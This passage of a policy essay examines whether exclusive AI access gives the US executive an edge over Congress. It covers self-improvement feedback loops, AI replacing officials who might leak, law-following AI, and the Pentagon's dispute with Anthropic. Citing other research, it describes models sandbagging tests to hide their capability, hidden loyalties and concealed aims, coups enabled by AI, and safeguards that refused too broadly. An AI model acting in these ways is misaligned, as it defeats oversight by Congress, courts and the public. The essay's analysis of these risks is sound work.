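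CAISI has early, less restricted access to models, and Congress has nothing like it. But CAISI's job is to measure what the models can do, such as whether they can plan a cyberattack, and there is no public evidence that it passes them on for the White House or other officials to use in their work.

Mythos was restricted, but the executive was not its only user, since the agencies that had it were sharing it with private companies. OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra similarly in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

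Models made for intelligence work come closer to being exclusive to the executive. In 2025, before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies that refuse less often when officials give them classified material. Congressional committees could not simply subscribe to these models. But their advantage was mostly in handling classified material, and Anthropic was selling closely related models to other customers.

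Removing a model's safeguards helps most with the tasks they block, which for the public version of Astra are advanced kinds of hacking. An official with the unrestricted version would have little advantage over a Senate office using the public one to draft a bill, compare budget estimates or prepare questions for a hearing. The part of frontier AI that the executive has had nearly to itself is therefore useful for a few things, like an old secret weapon, while most of the general-purpose part has been on sale.

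In practice, a safeguard that mistakes ordinary work for hacking also makes the public version worse at that work. Anthropic acknowledged complaints that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and according to Londoño, the version that returned in July switched to weaker models more often. A developer could also restrict persuasion or political strategy. If it lifted those limits for the White House but not for Congress, the executive would gain an advantage in the contests between the branches where a satellite was useless.

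No government is publicly known to have a frontier model that no outsider has. That is only moderately reassuring, since the US government kept CORONA's pictures classified for 35 years. A secret frontier model would be harder to hide than a film capsule, because it would need very large data centers and specialists who mostly work for a handful of companies. An unknown model ahead of everything on the market, if one exists, is more likely to be inside one of those companies, which routinely have unreleased models. The company's staff would then have a lead over both the president and Congress.

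### What Congress and the courts can use

Congress does not use all the AI tools it could buy. Senate staff can use three chat tools, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, at no cost to their offices, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. But as of September 2026, the Senate's sergeant at arms, who is responsible for its cybersecurity, had not authorized any AI agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, which customers outside the Senate can buy. The approved tools also cannot open Senate drives, shared folders or email on their own.

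This restriction would matter a great deal in the subpoena example. A chat tool can help a lawyer answer one of the agency's claims if she copies the text into it. An agent could work through thousands of claims in a folder and draft an answer to each. Under the Senate's rules, a committee might have a frontier model and still work more like the committee without one, because someone would have to copy each claim into the chat tool.

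The House is less restrictive than the Senate. Its Office of the Chief Administrative Officer approves tools for particular uses, and a staff member told NPR that products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are approved in various situations. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to an interviewer about the Senate's "crazy rules" and said his office does research with an AI staffer named Albert. His office did not tell NPR what Albert runs on or whether it complies with the rules.

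NPR's sources disagree about whether the caution is justified. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology-industry policy group, thinks security is often a pretext, because large companies with sensitive customer data use these tools successfully. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute accepts that an agent could send data out of the Senate, but he mainly attributes the delay to incentives, because the sergeant at arms would take the blame if something went wrong. Schuman thinks Senate leaders could speed up approval simply by having their senior staff ask for it.

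Kovacevich's comparison with companies omits that Congress investigates the executive. In 2014 the CIA searched a network that Senate investigators were using, and an agent that can read a committee's whole drive would give anyone who managed to misuse it another way to reach those files. That risk is a reason to choose systems carefully and perhaps to run some of them on Congress's own computers, but not to forgo agents altogether.

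Judges can use AI too, sometimes with embarrassing results. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that permits experiments but warns against handing judicial decisions to AI. That October, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told Senator Charles Grassley that people in their chambers had used ChatGPT and Perplexity in preparing orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders. The problem was that their staff had used public tools without enough checking, not that executive secrecy had kept better ones from them.

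Executive agencies, by contrast, have reported 3,611 uses of AI in their public inventories. The number indicates how much more the executive does with AI, but it doesn't measure how much of that use is exclusive. An entry may be a small pilot or a tool that thousands of people use, and many of the systems are far simpler than a frontier model. The inventories also leave out intelligence work and most military work. As with the computers of 1966, part of the gap exists because the executive has much more work for the machines to do.

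Some of the gap comes from secrecy. Unless the executive tells them, senators can't find out which models the NSA director has designated, what the classified tests measure, or what the unpublished framework allows officials to do with a model they receive early. Senators would need a briefing, a subpoena or a law to get this information, and new software on Senate computers would not help.

The bar on agents is different because the Senate imposed it on itself. If the sergeant at arms lifted it, Senate staff could use the public models that civilian agencies use, subject to cost and ordinary security rules. They would still lack unreleased models and unrestricted versions. In most of their work, such as reading records, checking figures and drafting questions, the Senate's own rules probably hindered them more in 2026 than the executive's secrecy did.

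## Does the advantage grow by being used?

In 2026 American officials usually had a new model only a few weeks before other people did. That head start would be much more serious if using the model made the lead larger or longer. People who expect this call the advantage self-reinforcing, a term that covers two different processes. In the technical loop, AI helps build better AI, so whoever has the best model can improve it faster. In the institutional loop, whoever has the best model uses it to keep others from getting one, for example by winning support for restrictions.

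The technical loop would widen the capability gap, and the institutional loop would make it last. A president could benefit from the institutional loop without knowing how to train a model. The technical loop runs on a developer's computers, so to benefit from it a president would have to control the developer, or at least get its newest models early.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

If AI capability doubles every D months, a party that is L months ahead of another is 2^(L/D) times as capable. If D is four months, a one-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable, a four-month lead 2 times, and a one-year lead 8 times. On these assumptions, the 30 days of early access in the June 2026 executive order would give a capability advantage of about 20 percent.

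Such ratios are only as meaningful as the measure behind them, and the length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor measure of political power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses task length to measure capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites its finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. If D is four months, a rival a year behind would manage about two hours. But a president with the 16-hour model is not eight times as likely to win a lawsuit as a committee with the two-hour one. The committee's staff could split a long job into shorter pieces, and the president might gain more from a well-judged phone call to a senator than from two days of programming by the model.

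If the leader's and the follower's capabilities have the same constant doubling time, fast progress does not increase the ratio between them. A leader who is twice as capable today will still be twice as capable in a year.

The ratio widens if a party's growth rate rises with the level it has reached. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate this with two economies that follow the same accelerating curve, e^(t²), but one is a unit of time ahead. The ratio between them is e^(2t+1), so the leading economy is about 20 times as large at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2, although its head start is still one unit of time.

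The table applies the same idea, with invented numbers, to two AI developers, one always four months behind the other. On the steady path, capability doubles every four months. On the accelerating path, each doubling takes four months up to level 2, two months between levels 2 and 8, and one month above level 8.

| Month | Steady path: leader | Steady path: follower | Ratio | Accelerating path: leader | Accelerating path: follower | Ratio |
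|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 128 | 8 | 16 |

By month 12, the leader on the accelerating path has reached level 128 and is 16 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches that level four months later, in month 16, so the gap would close completely if progress stopped there. The technical loop widens the gap in capability but not in time, so a great deal depends on what the leader can do in those four months.

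The speedup also has to come from each developer's own AI. If a better chip halved everyone's doubling time on the same day, the leader would stay twice as capable, and the follower would be two months behind instead of four.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists a widening gap of this kind as a danger because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The essay also identifies a limit, the generation time, which is how long it takes to use one AI system to build the next. Growth would probably stop accelerating once developers could not shorten the generation time any further. If they needed several weeks to train and test each model, a president with a few months of exclusive access would see only a few rounds of improvement.

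### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company estimated that its model Claude led less than 1 percent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent for March, so nearly all of the rise happened in five months. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborated with people. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

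Anthropic graded itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly but sped up nothing else, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would still take people as long as before. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began writing so much code that human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

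Estimates of the speedup vary. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, Anthropic's research as a whole may not be twice as fast, since a researcher who writes experiments twice as quickly may have to wait just as long for the computers to run them.

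Asking researchers how much AI helps them does not settle how much it speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

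Nine economists have tried to work out how strong the technical loop would have to be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. Their condition is that three effects, multiplied together, come to more than 1:

- how strongly research effort improves algorithms, which they put at about 1
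- how strongly better algorithms improve the model, about 6.5
- how strongly a better model adds to research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence

The last effect therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

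Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the company's coding agent came out and any productivity gain was still doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive. Because the engineers probably overestimated their gains, the true figure may be below 9 percent.

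The same threshold determines whether a lead widens. Below it, better AI still helps a developer, but each advance makes the next proportionally harder, so a rival with the same staff and computers gradually catches up. On these figures, the technical loop was speeding up research in 2026 but was not yet strong enough to widen a lead by itself.

The margin is not very reassuring, though, because nine percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

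Congress could not easily tell from outside whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic itself points out that public benchmarks do not show how much AI speeds up AI development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why watching the pace of progress is not enough either. A developer with a lot of money and computers can advance quickly even though each gain leads to a smaller one, while another developer's gains may already be compounding, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

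The technical loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A computer can test within seconds whether a program runs faster, while a president may need years to find out whether advice about a coalition was good. A leading developer's model could therefore become far better at hacking without becoming much better at political strategy. The president's advantage would then be larger but narrower, more like the advantage a secret weapon gives.

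### Who owns the technical loop?

Using a model to write legal briefs does not give an agency a better model. The developer runs the research that leads to the next one. The agency's payments help the developer buy more chips, an effect Cunningham and colleagues include in a fuller version of their model, where income from AI pays for computers and data. But if the developer sells the improved model to everyone, Congress benefits from the agency's spending too.

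If the executive controlled a leading AI developer, as it would under Aschenbrenner's plan for a government project, it would also control the use of AI to build better AI. The president would decide how much computing power went to research and who could use each new model. Davidson and colleagues think that centralizing AI development in this way could give the project a lead of many years.

Short of that, officials could benefit from getting models very early. Davidson and colleagues note that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and that a delay of months could mean an enormous gap once progress accelerates. On the accelerating path in the table, a four-month delay meant a ratio of 2 at first and 16 eight months later. If an agency always received models four months before Congress, its advantage would grow in the same way, even if it did no AI research.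 The agency would still depend on the company, whose employees would have the model at least as early.

A government that took over a developer and kept its work secret might weaken the technical feedback loop. In Burtsev's model, developers learn from each other by exchanging scientific information, reusing software and hiring from the same pool of people. Progress can then amplify itself across the industry even if it couldn't do so within any single developer.

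Suppose every gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each gain then produces 1.1 times as much in the next round, so progress builds on itself. Now the government takes over one laboratory and stops it from sharing anything, though its researchers still read what the other publishes. The secret laboratory still benefits from its rival's ideas, but the rival can no longer improve on the secret ones and pass back the results. Within each laboratory, a gain now leads to only 0.7 times as much in the next round, so the gains eventually die out. These numbers are invented too, and a government that had taken over most of the country's chips and researchers might not need ideas from anyone else.

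### Can the executive use a lead to keep it?

The institutional loop works only if the executive gains political influence from its access to the model, uses that influence to restrict other people's access, and prolongs its lead by doing so. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading AI project could lobby for limits on its competitors, buy up chips or sabotage rival projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a country or company could use temporary influence to shape regulation in its own favor. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid technological change might briefly give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. These are all predictions, and none of the three works describes anyone having done this with AI.

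The evidence that access brings influence is indirect. Models have out-argued champion debaters, but most of their effect on people's opinions faded. There is no public evidence that any American official has used a restricted model to win a dispute with Congress. A president might also use a restricted model to win reelection and so keep control of the model.

It is much clearer that the executive can restrict access, as it did with Mythos and Fable 5 in 2026. But officials relied on ordinary political pressure and existing law, and nothing suggests they needed a model's help. These cases therefore do not show that having AI made the executive better at keeping it from others.

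The restrictions did little to prolong the government's lead. OpenAI matched Mythos within about a month, and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks.

The government's use of a model may also lead it to restrict others' access, even without a brilliant political strategy or bad intentions. Some officials reportedly feared that more Mythos customers would hamper the government's own work, and this kind of worry grows as agencies find more uses for a model.

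Secrecy could also help. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders of an AI project might hide how capable their best model is, even by having it do badly in tests on purpose. A committee is unlikely to demand access to a model it thinks is mediocre.

How long the executive could keep a lead this way depends on how much extra time each round brings. Suppose two months of exclusive access allow officials to obtain one more month, which allows them to obtain another two weeks, and so on. The total would always stay under four months. The lead would have no natural end only if each month of access brought at least one more month. The events of 2026 suggest that the executive was well below that rate, though it may not have been trying to keep the models for itself.

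### Secrecy that protected itself before AI

Agencies used secrets to protect their position long before they had AI. During the missile-gap controversy, the Air Force withheld its evidence for suspected launch sites while its high estimates supported more military spending. The Defense Department also kept scientific documents out of a library that served Congress.

Such protection did not always last. Satellite photographs undercut the Air Force's numbers in 1961, and the CIA's search of a Senate committee's network did not stop the committee from publishing its findings.

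Officials themselves had to do the political work of keeping earlier classified technologies secret. A general-purpose model could do much of that work, including writing the arguments for denying a committee access to the same model. Exclusive access already helped institutions keep that access, but AI could reduce the effort this takes.

### Rivals, limits and elections

Competition between developers works against both loops. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports ratings based on people's comparisons of models' answers. As of March 2026, Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 percent of the time. If AI-assisted research had been enough to put one company well ahead, the scores should have been further apart. But Claude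 was leading only about 1 percent of Anthropic's research at the time, so the March figures don't measure what happened as that share rose to 26 percent.

Open-weight models, which Congress could run for itself, were falling slightly further behind closed ones. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 percent in August 2024 and by 3.3 percent in March 2026. The spread of AI capabilities still limits how long the executive could keep a given level of capability to itself, but it does not guarantee that the gap will keep shrinking.

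The technical loop may also run into physical limits. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. AI could propose many more experiments, but running them would still require chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

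Political influence has different limits. A president who already has the votes for a bill gains little from a better argument for it, and some senators will vote against it whatever anyone tells them.

The people who built the advantage can lose all of it in an election. A new president would inherit the government's models and could use them against the party that had kept them secret, so a party that expects to lose has a reason to share access before it loses. How much an election limits the institutional loop depends on timing. A two-month lead in the spring of an odd-numbered year would probably run out long before the next congressional election. The same lead in September and October of an election year could help elect a Congress willing to extend it.

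## Does AI remove the people on whom earlier secret programs depended?

A president cannot run a secret program alone. The U-2 needed pilots, mechanics and photo interpreters, and the NSA's interception of telegrams under SHAMROCK needed company staff, couriers and analysts. Any of these people could refuse an order, resign, testify to a committee or take documents to a newspaper. A president who wants to do something illegal has to consider that risk, and it may deter him. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would be in a position to obstruct or expose the program.

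Even a mediocre AI system would remove the executive's dependence on human staff if it followed orders and did not disclose the program.

### How well did refusals and leaks work?

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the Pentagon contractor RAND, had helped write a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam since 1945. He began copying its roughly 7,000 pages in October 1969 and first offered them to senators who opposed the war, but the senators did not publish them. In June 1971 the New York Times began printing what became known as the Pentagon Papers. The Nixon administration sued to stop it, and the Supreme Court ruled against the administration within three weeks. The papers showed that officials had prepared plans to bomb North Vietnam in 1964, while President Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of restraint. The plans were seven years old when the public learned of them, and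 American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The collection had begun in October 2001. A secret surveillance court had approved it since 2006 and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it, but neither had stopped it. The leak led to its end in 2015, when a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorize it and Congress ended the bulk collection.

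A refusal inside the same set of surveillance programs had a faster but smaller effect. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department office that tells agencies what the law allows, concluded in 2004 that part of the surveillance lacked an adequate legal basis. In March of that year, acting attorney general James Comey refused to certify it. President George W. Bush renewed the programs without Comey's signature and gave way only when Comey and the director of the FBI were ready to resign. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but in July a surveillance court judge authorized the collection under a different legal theory. The phone records program continued throughout.

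Nobody can say how often such resistance succeeds, because we can't count the programs that were never exposed or the illegal orders that officials quietly talked their superiors out of. O'Keefe and colleagues add the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib to the scandals that insiders exposed. But SHAMROCK also involved many people, and it lasted nearly thirty years. People are a slow and unreliable check, so a president who replaced them with AI would remove less protection than the famous leaks suggest. He would also remove the fear of a leak, which may have prevented abuses that nobody has heard of.

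### What changes when AI does the work

O'Keefe and colleagues expect four changes. The first is less resistance to unlawful orders. The law protects federal employees from punishment for refusing such orders, and a later president could prosecute them for obeying. They also have their own political and moral views. An AI system has no career to lose and cannot go to prison, and unless the law requires otherwise, its makers will probably optimize it to obey its superiors and ultimately the president.

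The second change is fewer disclosures. A government will build its AI systems to protect secrets, so by default they won't disclose them to reporters. Officials who know this may give AI their most controversial work, which a conscientious employee would be most likely to expose.

Speed is the third. A judge may need a day or two to halt an unlawful action. If an agency's staff need weeks to cancel 10,000 grants, the judge has time to stop most of the cancellations, but an AI system might finish them all within an hour. The grantees could still sue afterwards, though remedies are harder to get by then, especially against the federal government.

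Finally, AI may make it harder to tell who is responsible for an act. A citizen can usually find out whether the man at the door is a federal officer, but if an AI system hacked a rival politician's email, investigators might never trace the hack to the agency behind it.

How much the second change matters depends on how many people remain. Rozenshtein's figure for Project Maven, 20 people in place of 2,000, suggests how large the reduction could be, but he does not name the unit or the exact task. The figure concerns video analysis and does not show that a whole agency could shrink a hundredfold.

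Suppose each person in a program has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person exposes it is about 86 percent with 2,000 people (1 − 0.999^2000) and about 2 percent with 20.

The real difference could be larger, because a president could hand-pick 20 people for loyalty but would struggle to do so with 2,000. It could also be smaller, because most people in a big program see only their own part, while each of the 20 might understand the whole. Ellsberg and Snowden did so much damage to official secrecy because their jobs gave them access to far more than one person's work. Snowden had been a systems administrator, a role that AI systems also require.

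### The president's preferences in every office

An official is more likely to delay, read an instruction narrowly or not know what the president wants than to resist as dramatically as Comey did. Rozenshtein, who once worked as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, thinks these everyday obstacles have limited presidents more than the Constitution has. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves the rest to a civilian workforce of nearly three million.

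Rozenshtein warns of what he calls a "cognitive proxy", a model the White House would train on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run their memos and recommendations through it. The model could estimate what the president would think about a wetlands permit or a rule on organic labels that he had never heard of. To keep it accurate, staff would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and feed his corrections back into it.

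In the interview *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith, whose legal review led to the refusal of 2004, presses Rozenshtein on how this would work in practice. He raises an American attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. Goldsmith asks whether a model trained on Trump would have predicted that. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least in such prominent cases, where the president's own people are already trying to please him. He claims only that AI might predict a president's wishes better than officials do across many smaller decisions.

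Most of the executive's work, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as claims for benefits or asylum. Rozenshtein thinks it would already be technically easy to build a model that scores every asylum application. A president could set it to approve almost none or almost all of them. Today he would have to persuade a corps of asylum officers, some of whom would apply the law as they understood it.

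The proxy limits officials' discretion without necessarily removing the officials. If every decision has to pass through the president's model, officials who submit memos to it can no longer quietly act on their own judgment, but they can still see its instructions and report them. Fewer people could do so if a system decided the cases itself.

Goldsmith also doubts that the US government is competent enough to build this within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agrees about the government as a whole, but expects it sooner in narrow areas like asylum. Although his lecture predicted a structural transformation of the presidency, he told Goldsmith he would be content to call the change a difference in degree. He added that for people who study executive power, a president who is 10 percent more powerful would already be a very big deal.

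### A workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues go much further, because they assume AI that can fully replace officials, engineers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs other people to fight, govern and keep the economy running, and those people can desert him. A leader whose AI workforce was loyal to him alone would no longer need them. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, and after a coup he could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

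They do not expect AI systems to obey a head of state unconditionally by default, since the public and the legislature would probably watch military systems closely. But a head of state has authority over the armed forces and could insist that military robots obey him. In one of their scenarios, developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and the government deploys them anyway during a crisis with a rival power. The leader would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

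No country has armed forces like this. Davidson and colleagues say that today's military AI only follows instructions and that human operators are responsible for obeying the law. They think autonomous systems would sometimes have to refuse orders that a commander insists are legal, but acknowledge that armies may not want to trust a machine with that judgment.

### What exclusive access adds

These effects come from the executive's use of AI, and most of them would remain if Congress had the same model. If an agency replaced its asylum officers with a model, giving a congressional committee a copy would not bring back the officers who might have testified. The committee also could not use its copy to find out what instructions the president's copy had been given.

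A shared model would help Congress in a smaller way, by letting committee staff test whether it complied with an unlawful order. The test would not be conclusive, because the executive might have retrained its own version or added instructions.

Davidson and colleagues describe three situations in which exclusive access makes replacing people with AI more dangerous. A head of state with the best AI advisers could ask them how to get AI systems loyal to him into the army and whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup. He could also have AI develop weapons in secret, without human engineers who might blow the whistle. And the people checking a government's systems for hidden loyalties might miss them if their own AI was much weaker.

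An AI's hidden loyalty could be to someone other than the president. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the most likely person to insert one, because he controls the systems that build the next generation. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can conceal its aims until it gets a chance to act on them, but secretly building this behavior into a prominent model would currently be very difficult. A president who replaced his officials with a company's AI could therefore end up depending on the company.

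If a company sells its model, thousands of customers and researchers with no ties to the government find out what it refuses to do. A secret model has no such users, so a change that made it more obedient might go unnoticed outside the program. Exclusive access therefore removes these outside witnesses, in addition to those whom automation removes.

### Could the machines refuse instead?

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, so they could try to train them to refuse illegal ones too. Legal scholars call this "law-following AI". It might work better than human resistance, because a president can dismiss a reluctant official and look for a more pliable one, but every copy of a model would refuse in the same way until someone retrained or replaced it.

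Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the idea makes sense but that how to carry it out is much less obvious. Part of the difficulty is technical, because a model would have to determine what the law requires in cases where good lawyers disagree. It may also lack the facts. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader could use AI to draft a legal justification for his coup that is careful enough for the army's systems to accept.

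Someone also has to decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Goldsmith once headed, needs reform, because a biased opinion from it could permit harmful uses of AI. Before 2004 the office had approved the surveillance that Goldsmith and Comey later objected to. A model that treated the office's opinions as final would have complied. To refuse, it would have had to overrule the government's lawyers on its own judgment. Congress could settle some of these questions by statute, but Rozenshtein doubts that it has the political will, and a president could veto the bill.

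Another reply is that digital work can leave better records than human work, because a computer system can store every instruction and action, while officials can agree on something in person and write nothing down. With a complete log, a committee might have learned in an afternoon what investigators of earlier programs had to reconstruct from memory and scattered files. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of systems that automatically report to designated committees, answer subpoenas or alert Congress to wrongdoing.

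None of that happens unless someone with power over the system wants it. Anthropic's Claude Gov, for instance, has a monitoring feature that records a risk score for each prompt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the feature cannot block the model's actions. Such a log helps Congress only if the executive keeps it and hands it over, whereas Ellsberg could decide for himself to copy the documents. Investigators may also find it hard to tell from a log why a model acted as it did.

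### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An AI supplier could take over part of the role that employees used to play by setting terms and refusing to serve a customer who breaks them. In 2026 the Pentagon tested whether a supplier could do this.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The following month Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches, so in principle the executive branch would not be its only user.

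Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

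At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. He gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. It is hard to reconcile calling the company a danger with treating it as indispensable.

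Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could do no business with it. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March. The company sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. The courts have reached different results so far:

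| Date in 2026 | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| April 8 | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation but speed up the case |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all claims | |
| September 25 | | Judges uphold the designation, 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

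In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Six days later, the president's budget office told Cabinet departments it was preparing safeguards so that they could use Anthropic's newest model, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*.

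In August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. By then, the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so it could still buy AI without Anthropic's limits.

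The D.C. Circuit applied a statute that defines risk more broadly than Lin's. Lin's statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit's covers manipulation by "any person", even without bad intentions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

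Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The case was still open in late November. The government had opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Lin's order remained in force, so other agencies could still use Claude.

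Anthropic's terms were a weak check on the executive even before the dispute. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude. Unlike an employee who takes part in illegal surveillance and so knows about it, Anthropic could have learned of a violation only if somebody told it.

Anthropic's real power was to refuse in public, much as an official does by resigning. Voters and members of Congress might otherwise never have learned that the Pentagon wanted to remove a contractual ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon could turn to companies that had raised no objection. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models. Few suppliers will want to follow Anthropic's example.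 Its refusal deprived the Pentagon of a model it admired, but also put Anthropic at risk of losing contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to evidence summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. Rozenshtein filed one too, so he is not a neutral observer of this case.

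The September ruling may matter more for law-following AI than for contracts. The majority counted restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as a reason to exclude it, and a tendency to refuse illegal orders would also come from training. The Pentagon could answer that it asks only for lawful uses and would lose nothing if a model refused unlawful ones. That answer works if the model and the Pentagon's lawyers agree about the law. But they could disagree, as Comey did with earlier government lawyers in 2004, and the Pentagon could then call the model's refusal a supply chain risk.

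### Would a more obedient bureaucracy be more democratic?

There is a respectable case for the Pentagon's position. Nobody elected Anthropic, and most people would not want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars the country may fight. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

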